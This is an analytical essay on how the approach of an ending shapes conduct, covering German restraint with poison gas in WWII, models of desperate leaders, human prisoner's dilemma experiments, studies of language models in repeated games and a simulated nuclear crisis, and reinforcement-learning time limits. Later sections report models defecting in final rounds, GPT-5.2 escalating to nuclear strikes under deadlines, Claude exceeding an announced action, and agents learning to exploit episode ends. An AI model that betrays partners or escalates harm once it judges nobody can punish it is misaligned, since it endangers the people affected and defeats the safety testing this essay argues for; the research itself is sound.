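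Germany never denounced the Convention. Its officers had reason to think about the German prisoners in Allied camps, whose number grew every week, and about how they themselves would be treated if captured. Leaving the treaty could not have saved them from defeat, so even a purely selfish general would have considered it a bad choice.

### Why Germany did not use gas

Poison gas is the better-known case of restraint. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war. Britain and Germany had ratified the protocol, while the United States had signed but not ratified it. Neither side relied on the treaty alone. According to American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985), Churchill publicly warned Hitler in May 1942 that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. Roosevelt threatened Japan with retaliation the next month, and in 1943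 he promised that the United States would never use gas first. By mid-1945, the United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, Germany 70,000 and Britain 40,000.

Leaders who thought they were losing were the most willing to break the rule. In June 1940, when Britain expected an invasion, Churchill supported a proposal by the head of the army, John Dill, to use gas against German troops as they landed. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* quotes other officers who objected. One feared that Germany would retaliate against a crowded island and that Britain would lose the moral advantage of keeping its promises. Dill's chief of staff replied, "Some of us would begin to wonder whether it really mattered which side won." The Germans never landed, so we don't know which view would have prevailed.

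Churchill again raised the idea of using gas in the summer of 1944, after German flying bombs had killed 2,700 people in Britain. He wanted to "drench the cities of the Ruhr", but only if it was a matter of life and death or would shorten the war by a year. His military advisers told him that gas would not be decisive, would divert bombers from better targets, and would probably bring German retaliation against England and perhaps against Allied prisoners. He gave way, complaining that he could not oppose "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

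Hitler discussed gas with his experts on 15 May 1943. Otto Ambros, a chemist and manager at IG Farben, reported that stocks of most types were less than half what the General Staff required. In Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal Volume VII*, he recalls that Hitler repeatedly asked about the other side's position. Hitler said that countries with oil could make more mustard gas, but that only Germany had tabun, a new nerve gas. Ambros replied that tabun had been public knowledge since 1902 and that the Allies could soon make far more of it than Germany.

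Ambros was wrong about how close the Allies were to having nerve gas. They had none, and Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen* calls his account of the likely counterattack exaggerated. Fear of retaliation can restrain a leader even when part of the threat is imaginary, although the Allies did have ordinary poison gas.

Pressure to use gas returned in August 1944 and grew as the front moved closer. Speer names Goebbels, Ley and Martin Bormann, Hitler's private secretary, as advocates of using it. He says that he asked Hitler in October for permission to stop production, and that Hitler insisted on continuing. In November he therefore cut off the chemicals that the factories needed, and production stopped around the turn of the year. The western Allies still worried that Germany might use its gas in the final weeks, though it never did. General George Marshall,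 the American army chief, later said that British fear of this was the main reason he did not press for gas at Okinawa in early 1945.

### Weighing the explanations

Fear of retaliation accounts for most of the German army's reluctance to use gas. Speer testified that no military leader favoured it, because Allied aircraft could have done terrible damage to unprotected German cities. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, said a gas attack would have crippled German supply columns, which depended on horses. The army left its gas shells in storage while the SS used gas to murder millions of people in its camps who could not retaliate, so a general objection to the weapon can't explain the difference.

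The same contrast makes Hitler's personal aversion a weak explanation. He had suffered a gas attack in 1918, and according to American Heritage, the memory probably played some part. But *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* finds little or no solid evidence connecting the two. Ambros did say that Hitler himself did not want to use gas, in a conversation where Hitler asked about stocks and the enemy's capacity.

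Practical difficulties mattered from the start. Legro (2000) points out that many of Germany's newest agents were not available in a usable form when the war began, and that early victories and a shortage of raw materials then made gas a low priority. By 1945 the Allies controlled the air and German transport was breaking down. These difficulties limited how much gas could have helped Germany, but it could still have fired some of what it had.

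Speer's claim to have prevented gas warfare needs more caution, because he was on trial for his life and wanted the judges to see him as a man who had resisted Hitler. He also described a plan to kill Hitler by putting gas into the ventilation of Hitler's bunker. He said he had blocked the supply of chemicals, which would have cut production without destroying existing stocks, but he did not describe refusing an order to attack. Ambros was also a defendant when he testified. Their accounts agree on who favoured gas, and the wartime record shows that Speer obstructed other orders, but neither account proves that Hitler wanted to use gas and that subordinates stopped him.

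Fear of retaliation probably explains why Germany did not use gas up to the end of 1944. It is less convincing for Hitler in March 1945, when he was ordering the destruction of German industry and had little reason to fear that the Allies would destroy more of it. In those weeks other people's fears mattered more, because he needed their cooperation to launch a gas attack. Speer said he opposed one because Germans should commit no international crimes that "could be held against the German people after they had lost the war".

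### Gas and the winning side

The United States is the other test case, because by the summer of 1945 it had little left to fear from retaliation. Germany had surrendered, and Japan had made only 7,500 tons of gas and could not deliver it beyond its main islands. If fear of the enemy were the only reason for American restraint, that restraint should have weakened at this point, and among the generals it did. Joseph Stilwell recommended using gas in the invasion of Japan, Douglas MacArthur saw no reason to wait, and Marshall argued that gas was no less humane than flamethrowers. Public support for using gas rose from a smaller minority in late 1943 to nearly 40%.

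Still, the United States did not use gas. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, had objected in 1944 that it would violate Christian ethics and the laws of war, and in June 1945 he reminded Marshall of Roosevelt's promise. Marshall apparently never took the plan to President Truman. The promise had made gas politically harder to use, even after Roosevelt's death. This is fairly good evidence that a rule can hold without the threat of retaliation in kind, but Japan surrendered in August, before the planned invasion. American Heritage suggests that Truman might have yielded if the fighting had lasted into the winter. The United States had also dropped two atomic bombs on cities before the surrender, so its restraint was more about a particular weapon than about sparing civilians.

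### A leader's horizon and a country's

Speer wrote to Hitler on 18 March 1945 that Germany would collapse within four to eight weeks, and that its leaders had a duty to leave the people a basis for life. The surrender came just over seven weeks later. According to Speer's letter of 29 March, Hitler replied that "If the war is to be lost the nation will also perish", and that it would be wiser for Germans to destroy the basis of their existence themselves. On 19 March Hitler ordered the destruction of industry, waterworks, food stores and railways. Speer may have written the 29 March letter partly with future judges in mind, but the demolition orders are documented separately.

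The chance of another round was close to zero for Hitler but close to one for Germany. Speer, who was 40, could expect to live in what remained of the country. He told the court that later German governments and generations would bear the responsibility for the destruction. He and others hid explosives, armed factory workers against demolition squads and held up evacuation orders. This was risky, since Hitler had eight officers shot for failing to destroy a bridge. But Speer also claimed that after January anyone could carry out sensible measures against official policy.

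A leader's interests can similarly diverge from the country's even when he has no wish for destruction. Political scientists call it gambling for resurrection when a losing leader takes a long shot because defeat could hardly make things worse for him. Suppose a leader will lose everything, a value of 0, whether the country surrenders today or in six months. Fighting on gives him a 5% chance of a reversal worth 100 to him, so its expected value is 5, and he fights. For the country, surrender today is worth −20, a later defeat −50, and a reversal 10. Fighting on is then worth 0.95 × (−50) + 0.05 × 10 = −47 to the country, compared with −20 for surrender. If a forbidden weapon raises the chance of a reversal to 7%, the expected value to the leader rises to 7, so he gains by using it however severely the enemy punishes the country.

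The German people did hear promises of such a reversal. Speer visited about 40 divisions from the summer of 1944 and found soldiers who believed that a miracle weapon would soon win the war. But a leader may also prolong a hopeless war without gambling on victory, for the sake of people who will outlive it. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project, Dönitz, who succeeded Hitler, testified that he considered the war militarily lost and continued it in the east only so that refugees could reach the west. As a defendant, he had reason to claim this motive.

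### Desperation and the targeting of civilians

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) examined interstate wars between 1816 and 2003 and found two main causes of attacks on civilians. One is the intention to conquer and annex territory whose inhabitants the attacker sees as a present danger and a source of later revolt. The other is desperation. In a long and costly war of attrition, a government anxious to win and to save its own soldiers' lives attacks civilians in the hope that the enemy will give up.

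Desperation in this sense differs from an endgame effect. A government can be desperate in the middle of a war, with no idea when it will end, and can hope to deal with the same enemy for decades afterwards. Downes's main example is the British blockade that starved Germany during the First World War. Britain was not about to disappear, and it won the war. In the conquest cases, an expected future increases the violence, because the attacker kills people it would otherwise have to govern. Expecting a long future encourages restraint only when the actor values the other side's survival.

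The condition of an army matters as well as the aims of its government. Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that weakness makes soldiers more desperate, loosens their commanders' control and makes it harder to tell fighters from civilians, while strength lets a government that wants to kill civilians do so more effectively. Germany in early 1945 fits the argument about weakness, with guards improvising murders on the road. But twelve years of propaganda had already taught them whom to kill, which weakness alone would not have done.

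### The justice dilemma

Leaders who lose a war may face prosecution afterward, and that prospect can change how they fight. Daniel Krcmaric's book *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) examines this effect in civil wars. A losing leader can often end the fighting by going into exile, but international prosecution has made exile unsafe for those responsible for atrocities. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018), Krcmaric argues that this gives leaders who might need refuge a reason not to order atrocities, but gives those who have already ordered them a reason to keep fighting.

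The same law can deter a leader from committing atrocities and keep him fighting once he has committed them. In a simple example, a leader values victory at 100, safe exile at 50 and a trial at 0. He has a 30% chance of winning and can flee if he loses, so his prospects are worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65. Atrocities would raise his chance of winning to 40%. If exile remains safe whatever he does, they raise the value to 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, and he commits them. If they cost him his refuge, the value falls to 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40, and he holds back. If he has already committed them and his chance of winning has dropped to 10%, he would leave for a safe exile worth 50. Without that option, fighting on is worth 10 and giving up is worth 0, so he stays.

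In his dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric (2015) tested this by comparing the periods before and after 1998, when states agreed to create the International Criminal Court and British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. He found that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. Civil wars under culpable leaders also lasted significantly longer after 1998, whereas culpability had made no difference before. A review of his book in the Foreign Service Journal (2021) reports that he also found exile less attractive to culpable leaders once prosecution became a real threat.

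The drop in atrocities is the weaker of the two main findings because much else changed in world politics around the same time. The result on the length of wars is harder to attribute to those changes, which would have had to affect culpable leaders in particular. But deterrence could produce part of this result. If the threat of prosecution dissuades cautious leaders from atrocities, those who still commit them will be an unusually ruthless or determined group, and their wars might last longer even if exile were still safe.

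## How people and language models act when told the end is near

In the last months of a war, defeat, fear of trial and the breakdown of command occur together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the approaching end. In an experiment, researchers can announce the last round and keep everything else the same. Economists have run such experiments with people for decades, and others now run them with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

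### People who know which round is the last

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), the economist Pedro Dal Bó compared games with fixed and random endings. Some students played a prisoner's dilemma for exactly one, two or four rounds with each partner. For others, a four-sided die rolled after each round decided whether the game continued, with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, so these games also lasted one, two or four rounds on average. No two students met in more than one game, so nobody could take revenge in a later one. The table gives the approximate share who cooperated in the first round.

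| Expected length | Fixed ending | Random ending |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 10% | 9% |
| Two rounds | 13% | 31% |
| Four rounds | 35% | 46% |

When the expected length is one round, the fixed-length and random-length games are identical, and students cooperated at nearly the same rate in both. In longer games, they cooperated more when they didn't know which round would be the last. In games of exactly four rounds, cooperation fell as the end approached, to about 11% in round 4, roughly the rate in one-round games.

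Even so, about a third of the students cooperated at the start of a four-round game, where backward induction predicts that nobody will. They may not yet have worked through that reasoning, in which case practice should teach them. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, examined whether practice had this effect, using data from five earlier experiments and a new one. In the new experiment, participants played 20 to 30 games of four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game and one of two sets of payoffs.

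Most players settled on cooperating with a cooperative partner up to a certain round and defecting from then on. As they gained experience, the first defection came earlier, whatever the game's length and payoffs. The overall rate of cooperation still rose in some experiments and fell in others, because more people can learn to cooperate at the start of a game while everyone learns to defect sooner at the end. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether experience destroys cooperation partly because they compared these overall rates.

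More people cooperate at the start when they stand to lose less by trying. Suppose a partner either always defects or cooperates until betrayed. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), cooperating until betrayed beats constant defection over n rounds if the chance of meeting the second kind of partner exceeds 1/(2n − 3). That threshold is 20% for four rounds and about 8% for eight. Cooperating therefore requires less optimism in a longer game, and Embrey and colleagues found that a measure of this kind accounted for much of the difference in early cooperation.

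Thirty games are too few to show where the unravelling stops. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) report a much longer online experiment, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games each over twenty consecutive weekdays. For several days the first defection came earlier and earlier in the games, as in the shorter experiments, but after about a week its timing settled. About 40% of the players were "resilient cooperators", who refused to try to defect first even though this cost them money.

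A large enough minority of resilient cooperators can make waiting worthwhile for everyone else. Suppose that a partner is a resilient cooperator with probability p and otherwise defects from round 9 onwards. A player who defects in round 8 earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over the last three rounds, whoever the partner is. A player who waits until round 10 earns 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 with a resilient cooperator and 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 otherwise. Waiting therefore earns 4 + 7p on average, which is at least 7 when p is at least 3/7, or about 43%. This threshold depends on the payoffs. As in the model of Kreps and colleagues, the selfish players in this example hold back because their partner might be someone who will keep cooperating.

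These experiments paid small sums and hurt nobody, so they are a weak guide to what soldiers do. But they suggest that the endgame effect in people depends on practice. Players needed dozens of endings to learn to defect a round or two earlier, and a head of government rarely experiences the end of more than one major war. If leaders resemble beginners, backward induction should influence them less than it influenced the players in Mao's experiment after a week.

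### What language models do in round ten

Language models start each game without memory of earlier ones, but they may have learned about final rounds from their training text. The largest test so far is Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 kinds of games, including ten where players could cooperate by giving up some of their own payoff. In the ten-round games, the instructions gave the number of rounds, the current round and the full history of play. The two options in the prisoner's dilemma were labeled with neutral letters, such as J and F, so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" could not influence the choice.

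The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

| Model (developer) | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% | 56 |
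| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 68 |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 378 |

Affonso puts human cooperation in the final round at 10% to 20%, so some models cooperate far more than people do at the end and others far less. Claude Opus 4.6 had no endgame effect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 games in round nine and in none in round ten. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate never rose above 2.7% in any round, so it could hardly fall at the end.

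Opus 4.6's fall from 100% to about 56% came well before the end and probably had more to do with its opponents than with the number of rounds left. The larger models, including all those in the table except GPT-5 Nano, played only against simple programs, including tit for tat, one that always defected and one that chose at random. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated but only 4.5% of the time after a defection, so by round nine it had presumably stopped cooperating with the hostile programs. Its conduct in round ten then looks like that of the player in the earlier example whose guilt disappears when the other side defects. It cooperates with a cooperative partner even when it has nothing left to gain, but rarely with one that has just defected.

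Gemini 3 Pro comes close to the best reply to a partner who reciprocates, which is to defect only in round ten. Affonso compares this pattern with the reputation-building model of Kreps and colleagues. He also found that the Gemini 3 models wrote about "trust" and "reputation" until round nine and about being "strategic" in round ten. But Gemini needs to look only one round ahead to behave like this. The behavior requires working out that nobody can punish a defection in round ten, but not that round nine is therefore unsafe.

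Affonso suggests that the Claude models cooperate in the last round because they value cooperation for its own sake. Their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in that round. He concedes that they may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction. Either could lead to the same choice, and a model's explanation of its choice does not prove what caused it.

Varying the payoff for betrayal could help show why Opus 4.6 cooperates in round ten, since a large enough gain can outweigh a player's acceptance of a norm. Affonso's games include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which betraying a cooperator earns 4, 5, 6 or 7 points. If Opus 4.6 cooperated less in round ten as this payoff rose, it would seem to be weighing the gain against a norm. If the payoff made no difference, the model might not be considering the last round at all, or it might hold to the norm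 at all four payoffs. The published round-ten rates combine all the versions, so they don't show whether the payoff made a difference.

They also combine the prisoner's dilemma with other games. In one, players take what they like from a shared resource, which collapses if they take too much in total. Even in the last round, holding back can be the selfish choice, because a greedy player may end up with nothing. Some of the cooperation in round ten may therefore be self-interested. This matters less for Gemini 3 Pro, which stopped cooperating everywhere.

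The difference between developers is also less consistent than it first appears. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost half of its cooperation in the last round, while its successor lost none. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved much like Google's models. The larger models played only one trial for each combination of game and opponent, so a few different results would change the percentages, but not enough to raise Gemini 3 Pro's zero to Opus 4.6's 57%.

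### Models that respond to the kind of ending

Affonso always told the models how many rounds there would be, so those results can't show whether this information affects how a model plays. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft by the independent researcher Teo (2026), varied the information in a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If all four give everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, but a player who keeps everything while the others give everything ends with 44. A player loses 0.6 tokens on each one given, whatever the others do, so backward induction predicts that selfish players will give nothing in any of the ten rounds.

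Teo tested several sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). In one version of the game, he told the models the number of rounds. In another, the game continued after each round with a stated probability. The instruction-trained form of the largest model he tested gave between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the ending was uncertain. The smaller models gave the same amount in both cases.

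The 32-billion-parameter model thus responded to the kind of ending in the same direction as Dal Bó's students. But when Teo told it that the last round had come, it kept giving its usual amount at all but one temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. He treats the exception as noise. People in a comparable experiment gave almost one token less with each passing round, while the average contribution at each model size rose slightly.

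Teo concludes that the model recognises a type of game and recalls how one plays it, without working out what the final round implies. The results fit this well, since a model that had learned that people cooperate more in open-ended relationships would give more in the second version and still fail to account for the last round of the first. However, a model that accounted for the last round and gave generously anyway would behave the same way. A simple check would be to ask the model beforehand what the other players would do in the final round.

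He also suggests that last-round defection may be an ability that only larger models have. Greater capability may let a model see that a last-round betrayal is safe, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 is far more capable than Qwen 2.5 and showed no drop either.

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had earlier varied how likely a game was to continue, without ever revealing the last round. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), they entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against well-known strategies. Depending on the tournament, the game had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, giving continuation probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. With the payoffs used earlier, the first two are high enough to sustain cooperation and the third is well below the threshold. In the tournament with a 75%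 chance of ending, the average game lasted only one and a third rounds.

Google's Gemini almost stopped cooperating in the tournament with the shortest games, whereas OpenAI's model kept cooperating nearly all the time. Payne recounts in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that, over almost 32,000 decisions, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and the OpenAI models' cooperativeness proved "catastrophic in hostile environments". In their written explanations, the models discussed both the time horizon and the opponent's likely strategy, but OpenAI's model shows that a player can discuss the shadow of the future without acting on it.

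### A nuclear crisis with a deadline

Payne, who teaches at King's College London, then moved from games played for points to simulated nuclear war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

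On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Actions scored 450 or higher involved the actual use of a nuclear weapon. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game at once.

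Nine of the games were "open-ended", although the models knew that these games would last at most 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline after 12, 15 or 20 turns, when the side holding more territory won. The table's win and loss counts leave out games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Record, open-ended | Record, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
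| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

Of the three models, only GPT-5.2 became strikingly more aggressive when games had a deadline. It lost every open-ended game but won three quarters of those with a deadline. The median of its most extreme action per game rose from 175, the value for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. Claude and Gemini were already aggressive in open-ended games, and a deadline hardly changed their average action.

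GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war in two games, both times because of an accident built into the rules. Whenever a model took a nuclear action, even a threat, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would raise the action by one to three steps. The opponent could not tell that it was an accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, scored at 950, and an accident raised it to full nuclear war, scored at 1,000. In the other, it chose a campaign of several tactical strikes, scored at 725, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident raised this by three steps to an attack on cities. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so in a single game.

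The accidents make GPT-5.2's record look somewhat more extreme than its decisions were. If we count the two games at the levels it chose on those turns, its median peak falls from 900 to about 790, still far above 175. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini in both games, so accidents may also have contributed to two of its six wins.

Payne sees the late strikes as a kind of betrayal, in which GPT-5.2 built up a reputation for restraint and then exploited it. In the game that it ended with tactical strikes, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack, and Gemini predicted another conventional attack for turn 19. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical strikes instead. It had announced that same campaign, but Gemini would see the announcement only after both had moved. Although the strikes surprised Gemini, they broke no promise. The simulation had no alliances or agreements,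 so the result concerns restraint under a deadline and not the keeping of promises.

### Losing the future or losing the game

A deadline in this simulation removed the future in which an opponent could retaliate, and it also meant that whoever was behind when it arrived lost. In a contest for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then used a nuclear weapon and won. This reads more like a losing leader's gamble on a reversal than a betrayal that was safe because nobody could retaliate. Either motive would have led to the same strike, and the simulation's design makes it impossible to tell them apart.

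Players also had less to lose from nuclear war on the last turn. Nuclear weapons destroyed forces on both sides, which hurts a state that has to keep fighting, but only territory counted at the deadline, so losing an army on the last turn did not affect a player's result.

Payne says he could not fully isolate the effect of time, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. He thinks time is the likely cause because the models behaved consistently across scenarios. But the descriptions of losing differed a great deal between scenarios. The table lists the four scenarios that had deadlines.

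| Scenario | Turns | What the briefing said | GPT-5.2's peaks | GPT-5.2's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral deposits | 15 | The side with less territory gets nothing | 450 and 725 | 2–0 |
| Standoff | 12 | Failure would be a major strategic defeat | 850 and 950 | 2–0 |
| Regime survival | 20 | Defeat meant prison or death for the leaders | 725 and 1,000 | 1–1 |
| First strike | 15 | The side that hesitated faced annihilation | 950 and 1,000 | 1–1 |

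GPT-5.2 escalated much further in the first-strike crisis than in the contest for minerals, though both had the same deadline. The briefing for the first-strike crisis said that the enemy might launch within hours and that only "decisive nuclear action" could succeed. A model that follows these instructions will attack early whether or not the game has a last turn. In that scenario, GPT-5.2's accidental war came on turn 5 of 15 and Gemini's deliberate one on turn 4, so neither resulted from a last-round decision. The briefing on regime survival also said that "all options must be considered" and explicitly mentioned the taboo on nuclear weapons.

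Timing is another reason for doubt, since half of the games with a deadline ended more than two turns before it. A player could win at any moment by gaining enough territory, so a decisive attack could prevent retaliation even without a deadline, as elimination does in Diplomacy. A deadline might still lead a player to attack earlier, to win before time runs out, but that differs from waiting until retaliation is impossible.

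Two of the open-ended games offer a useful comparison because they reached turn 40, the known last turn. In one of them, GPT-5.2 played against itself. One side had slowly lost territory and was about to lose by a small margin, yet neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. A known last turn was therefore not enough to make GPT-5.2 escalate here, even when it was behind. But the briefing for these games did not mention time, and the 40-turn limit may have played little part in the model's reasoning.

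Claude did escalate on turn 40 of the other game, against GPT-5.2. It announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened to destroy the enemy's cities. This is the best example in the study of a player breaking its word in a final round. But Claude gave a different reason, calling its position "catastrophic", and it had often gone beyond its announcements earlier in games. At the higher levels of escalation, it did so 60% to 70% of the time.

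The small number of games is a lesser problem than these, but it still matters. GPT-5.2 won six and lost six of its games against other models. If the deadlines had made no difference and the wins had fallen at random, the chance of it losing all four open-ended games would have been 15 in 495, or 3%. But two of its wins ended with accidents, and if those had been losses, the chance would have been 14%. Its opponents also differed, since three of the four open-ended games were against Claude and five of the eight others were against Gemini. Against Claude alone, it still lost all three open-ended games and won all three with deadlines.

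Affonso's games rule out desperation, the main rival explanation for late defection, because a ten-round prisoner's dilemma doesn't end in victory or defeat. Players keep the points from each round whatever happens next, and a player who has done badly can't make up the loss with one bold move. Gemini 3 Pro's drop to zero is therefore good evidence that some models defect because no further round remains. The evidence that GPT-5.2 does so is weak.

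Gemini 3 Flash took part in both studies. In Affonso's games, it cooperated much of the time, but its cooperation fell sharply in the last round, as Gemini 3 Pro's did. In Payne's simulation, its average action was almost the same with and without a deadline. An average over all turns could hide a jump on the last one, but the contrast is a reason not to treat sensitivity to the end as a fixed trait of a model. A deadline's effect may depend on how aggressive the model already was.

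### Testing a model under several endings

Payne concludes that developers should test a model's safety under different time limits, as well as in different scenarios and against different opponents. In his experiments, someone who had seen only GPT-5.2's open-ended games would have judged it a cautious model that loses rather than use nuclear weapons. His advice holds whether the deadline or the threat of defeat made the model escalate, because a real crisis can easily involve both.

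Payne thinks training a model to avoid harmful answers may set a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit. GPT-5.2's choices are consistent with this, since it held back for most of a game and never chose the highest level itself. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the training was the cause.

A test would have to change one condition at a time to show what a model is responding to, and Dal Bó's experiment is a good template. The same crisis, with the same briefing, could end after exactly ten turns or have a 10% chance of ending after each turn, which gives the same expected length. Some games could decide the winner by the position on the last turn, and others by the total over all turns, so that a late strike could no longer rescue a player who was far behind. If a model escalated only when the last position decided the winner, the prospect of defeat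 would be the likely cause. If it escalated near a known ending under both rules, the lack of future turns would be a better explanation.

In a third version, players could be told that the same two states will face a second crisis after the deadline. The player who was behind would still lose the first crisis, but the victim of a late attack could retaliate in the second. This would be closer to most wars, in which the enemies remain neighbors after the fighting stops.

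Such tests also need many more games than researchers have usually run. If a model launches no nuclear strikes in eight games, its true rate could still be as high as 31% of games, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1%, a researcher would need about 300 games without a strike.

Developers have since released newer models than the three Payne tested, and he expected their successors to behave differently. Affonso's data suggest that the differences can be large. Cooperation in the last round rose from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% for Sonnet 4.6. Overall cooperation among Google's small Flash models rose from 8% in version 2.0 to 57% in version 3. Among OpenAI's smallest models, it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to under 2% for GPT-5 Nano. A developer who has tested one version under several endings would therefore have to repeat the tests for the next version.

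## How episode length shapes what an agent learns

A language model can learn from its prompt that a game is about to end, but an agent can also learn about endings earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent often plays thousands or millions of episodes. If every episode stops after ten rounds, the agent gets far more practice at last rounds than even the people in Mao's month-long experiment.

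### What the agent counts as its future

An agent in training tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Designers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay:

return = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 points counts as 3 now, 2.7 one step later and about 1 ten steps later. An agent's return is the sum of these discounted rewards up to the end of the episode. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2017) describes the end of an episode as a state that leads only back to itself and gives no reward. Everything after the last step therefore has a value of zero, so an agent that ruins an ally on that step loses no future reward by it.

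In a puzzle called the Last Moment problem, an agent starts in a safe place, where it can wait and earn nothing or jump into a trap. It earns 1 point for jumping, then loses 1 point for every later step in the trap. The best plan is to wait until the final step and then jump, because the episode ends before the agent loses any points.

A simulated one-legged robot learned something similar. It earned rewards for moving forward in episodes of 300 steps. When Pardo and colleagues gave the agent the remaining time as an input, it hopped efficiently and then threw itself forward just before the limit. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

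Neither task has an opponent, but a late betrayal has the same structure, with a gain now and a penalty that would come only after the episode ends. Designers can create this incentive by accident. Common benchmark software stops episodes at a time limit, and agents then learn as if the task itself had ended.

### Ten rounds against an opponent who never forgives

The table compares three plans for a ten-round episode of the same prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against the unforgiving opponent.

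| Plan | Total points | Return from round 1 at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 19.5 |
| Defect only in round 10 | 32 | 20.3 |
| Defect from round 1 | 14 | 10.5 |

Viewed from round 1, the 2-point gain from defecting in the last round is nine steps away, so discounting shrinks it to about 0.8. But when the agent reaches round 10, it chooses between 5 points now and 3 points now, and discounting affects neither. Lowering γ below 0.5 would make things worse, because the opponent's future punishment would carry so little weight that the agent would do best to defect from round 1.

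Round 10 is also the easiest to learn. Many algorithms score a move by adding its reward to an estimate of later rewards, and these estimates are poor early in training. Nothing follows round 10, so the agent only has to learn that defecting against a cooperator earns 5 and cooperating with one earns 3.

A longer episode postpones the betrayal but doesn't remove the incentive for it. Over 100 rounds, constant cooperation earns 300 points, while defecting only in round 100 earns 302. The agent would cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect, though it might take longer to discover the extra 2 points because it would see fewer final rounds in the same amount of play.

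### Hiding the round number

An agent that doesn't know which round it is in can't save its defection for the end. Suppose it can see whether cooperation has broken down but can't tell one round from another, so it defects with the same probability p in every round until then. Over two rounds, its expected score against the unforgiving opponent is

6 + 2p − 2p².

At p = 0.5 this comes to 6.5, compared with 6 for constant cooperation, so occasional defection pays. Over three rounds the expected score is

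9 − 4p² + 2p³,

which is below 9 for any p above zero. The agent now does best never to defect.

The same holds for all longer episodes. Compared with constant cooperation, a first defection in round 10 of a ten-round episode gains 2 points. It breaks even in round 9, loses 2 points in round 8, and loses 2 more for each earlier round, reaching a loss of 16 in round 1. An agent that can't tell these rounds apart can't take the gain without risking the losses. Averaged over all ten rounds, a first defection loses 7 points.

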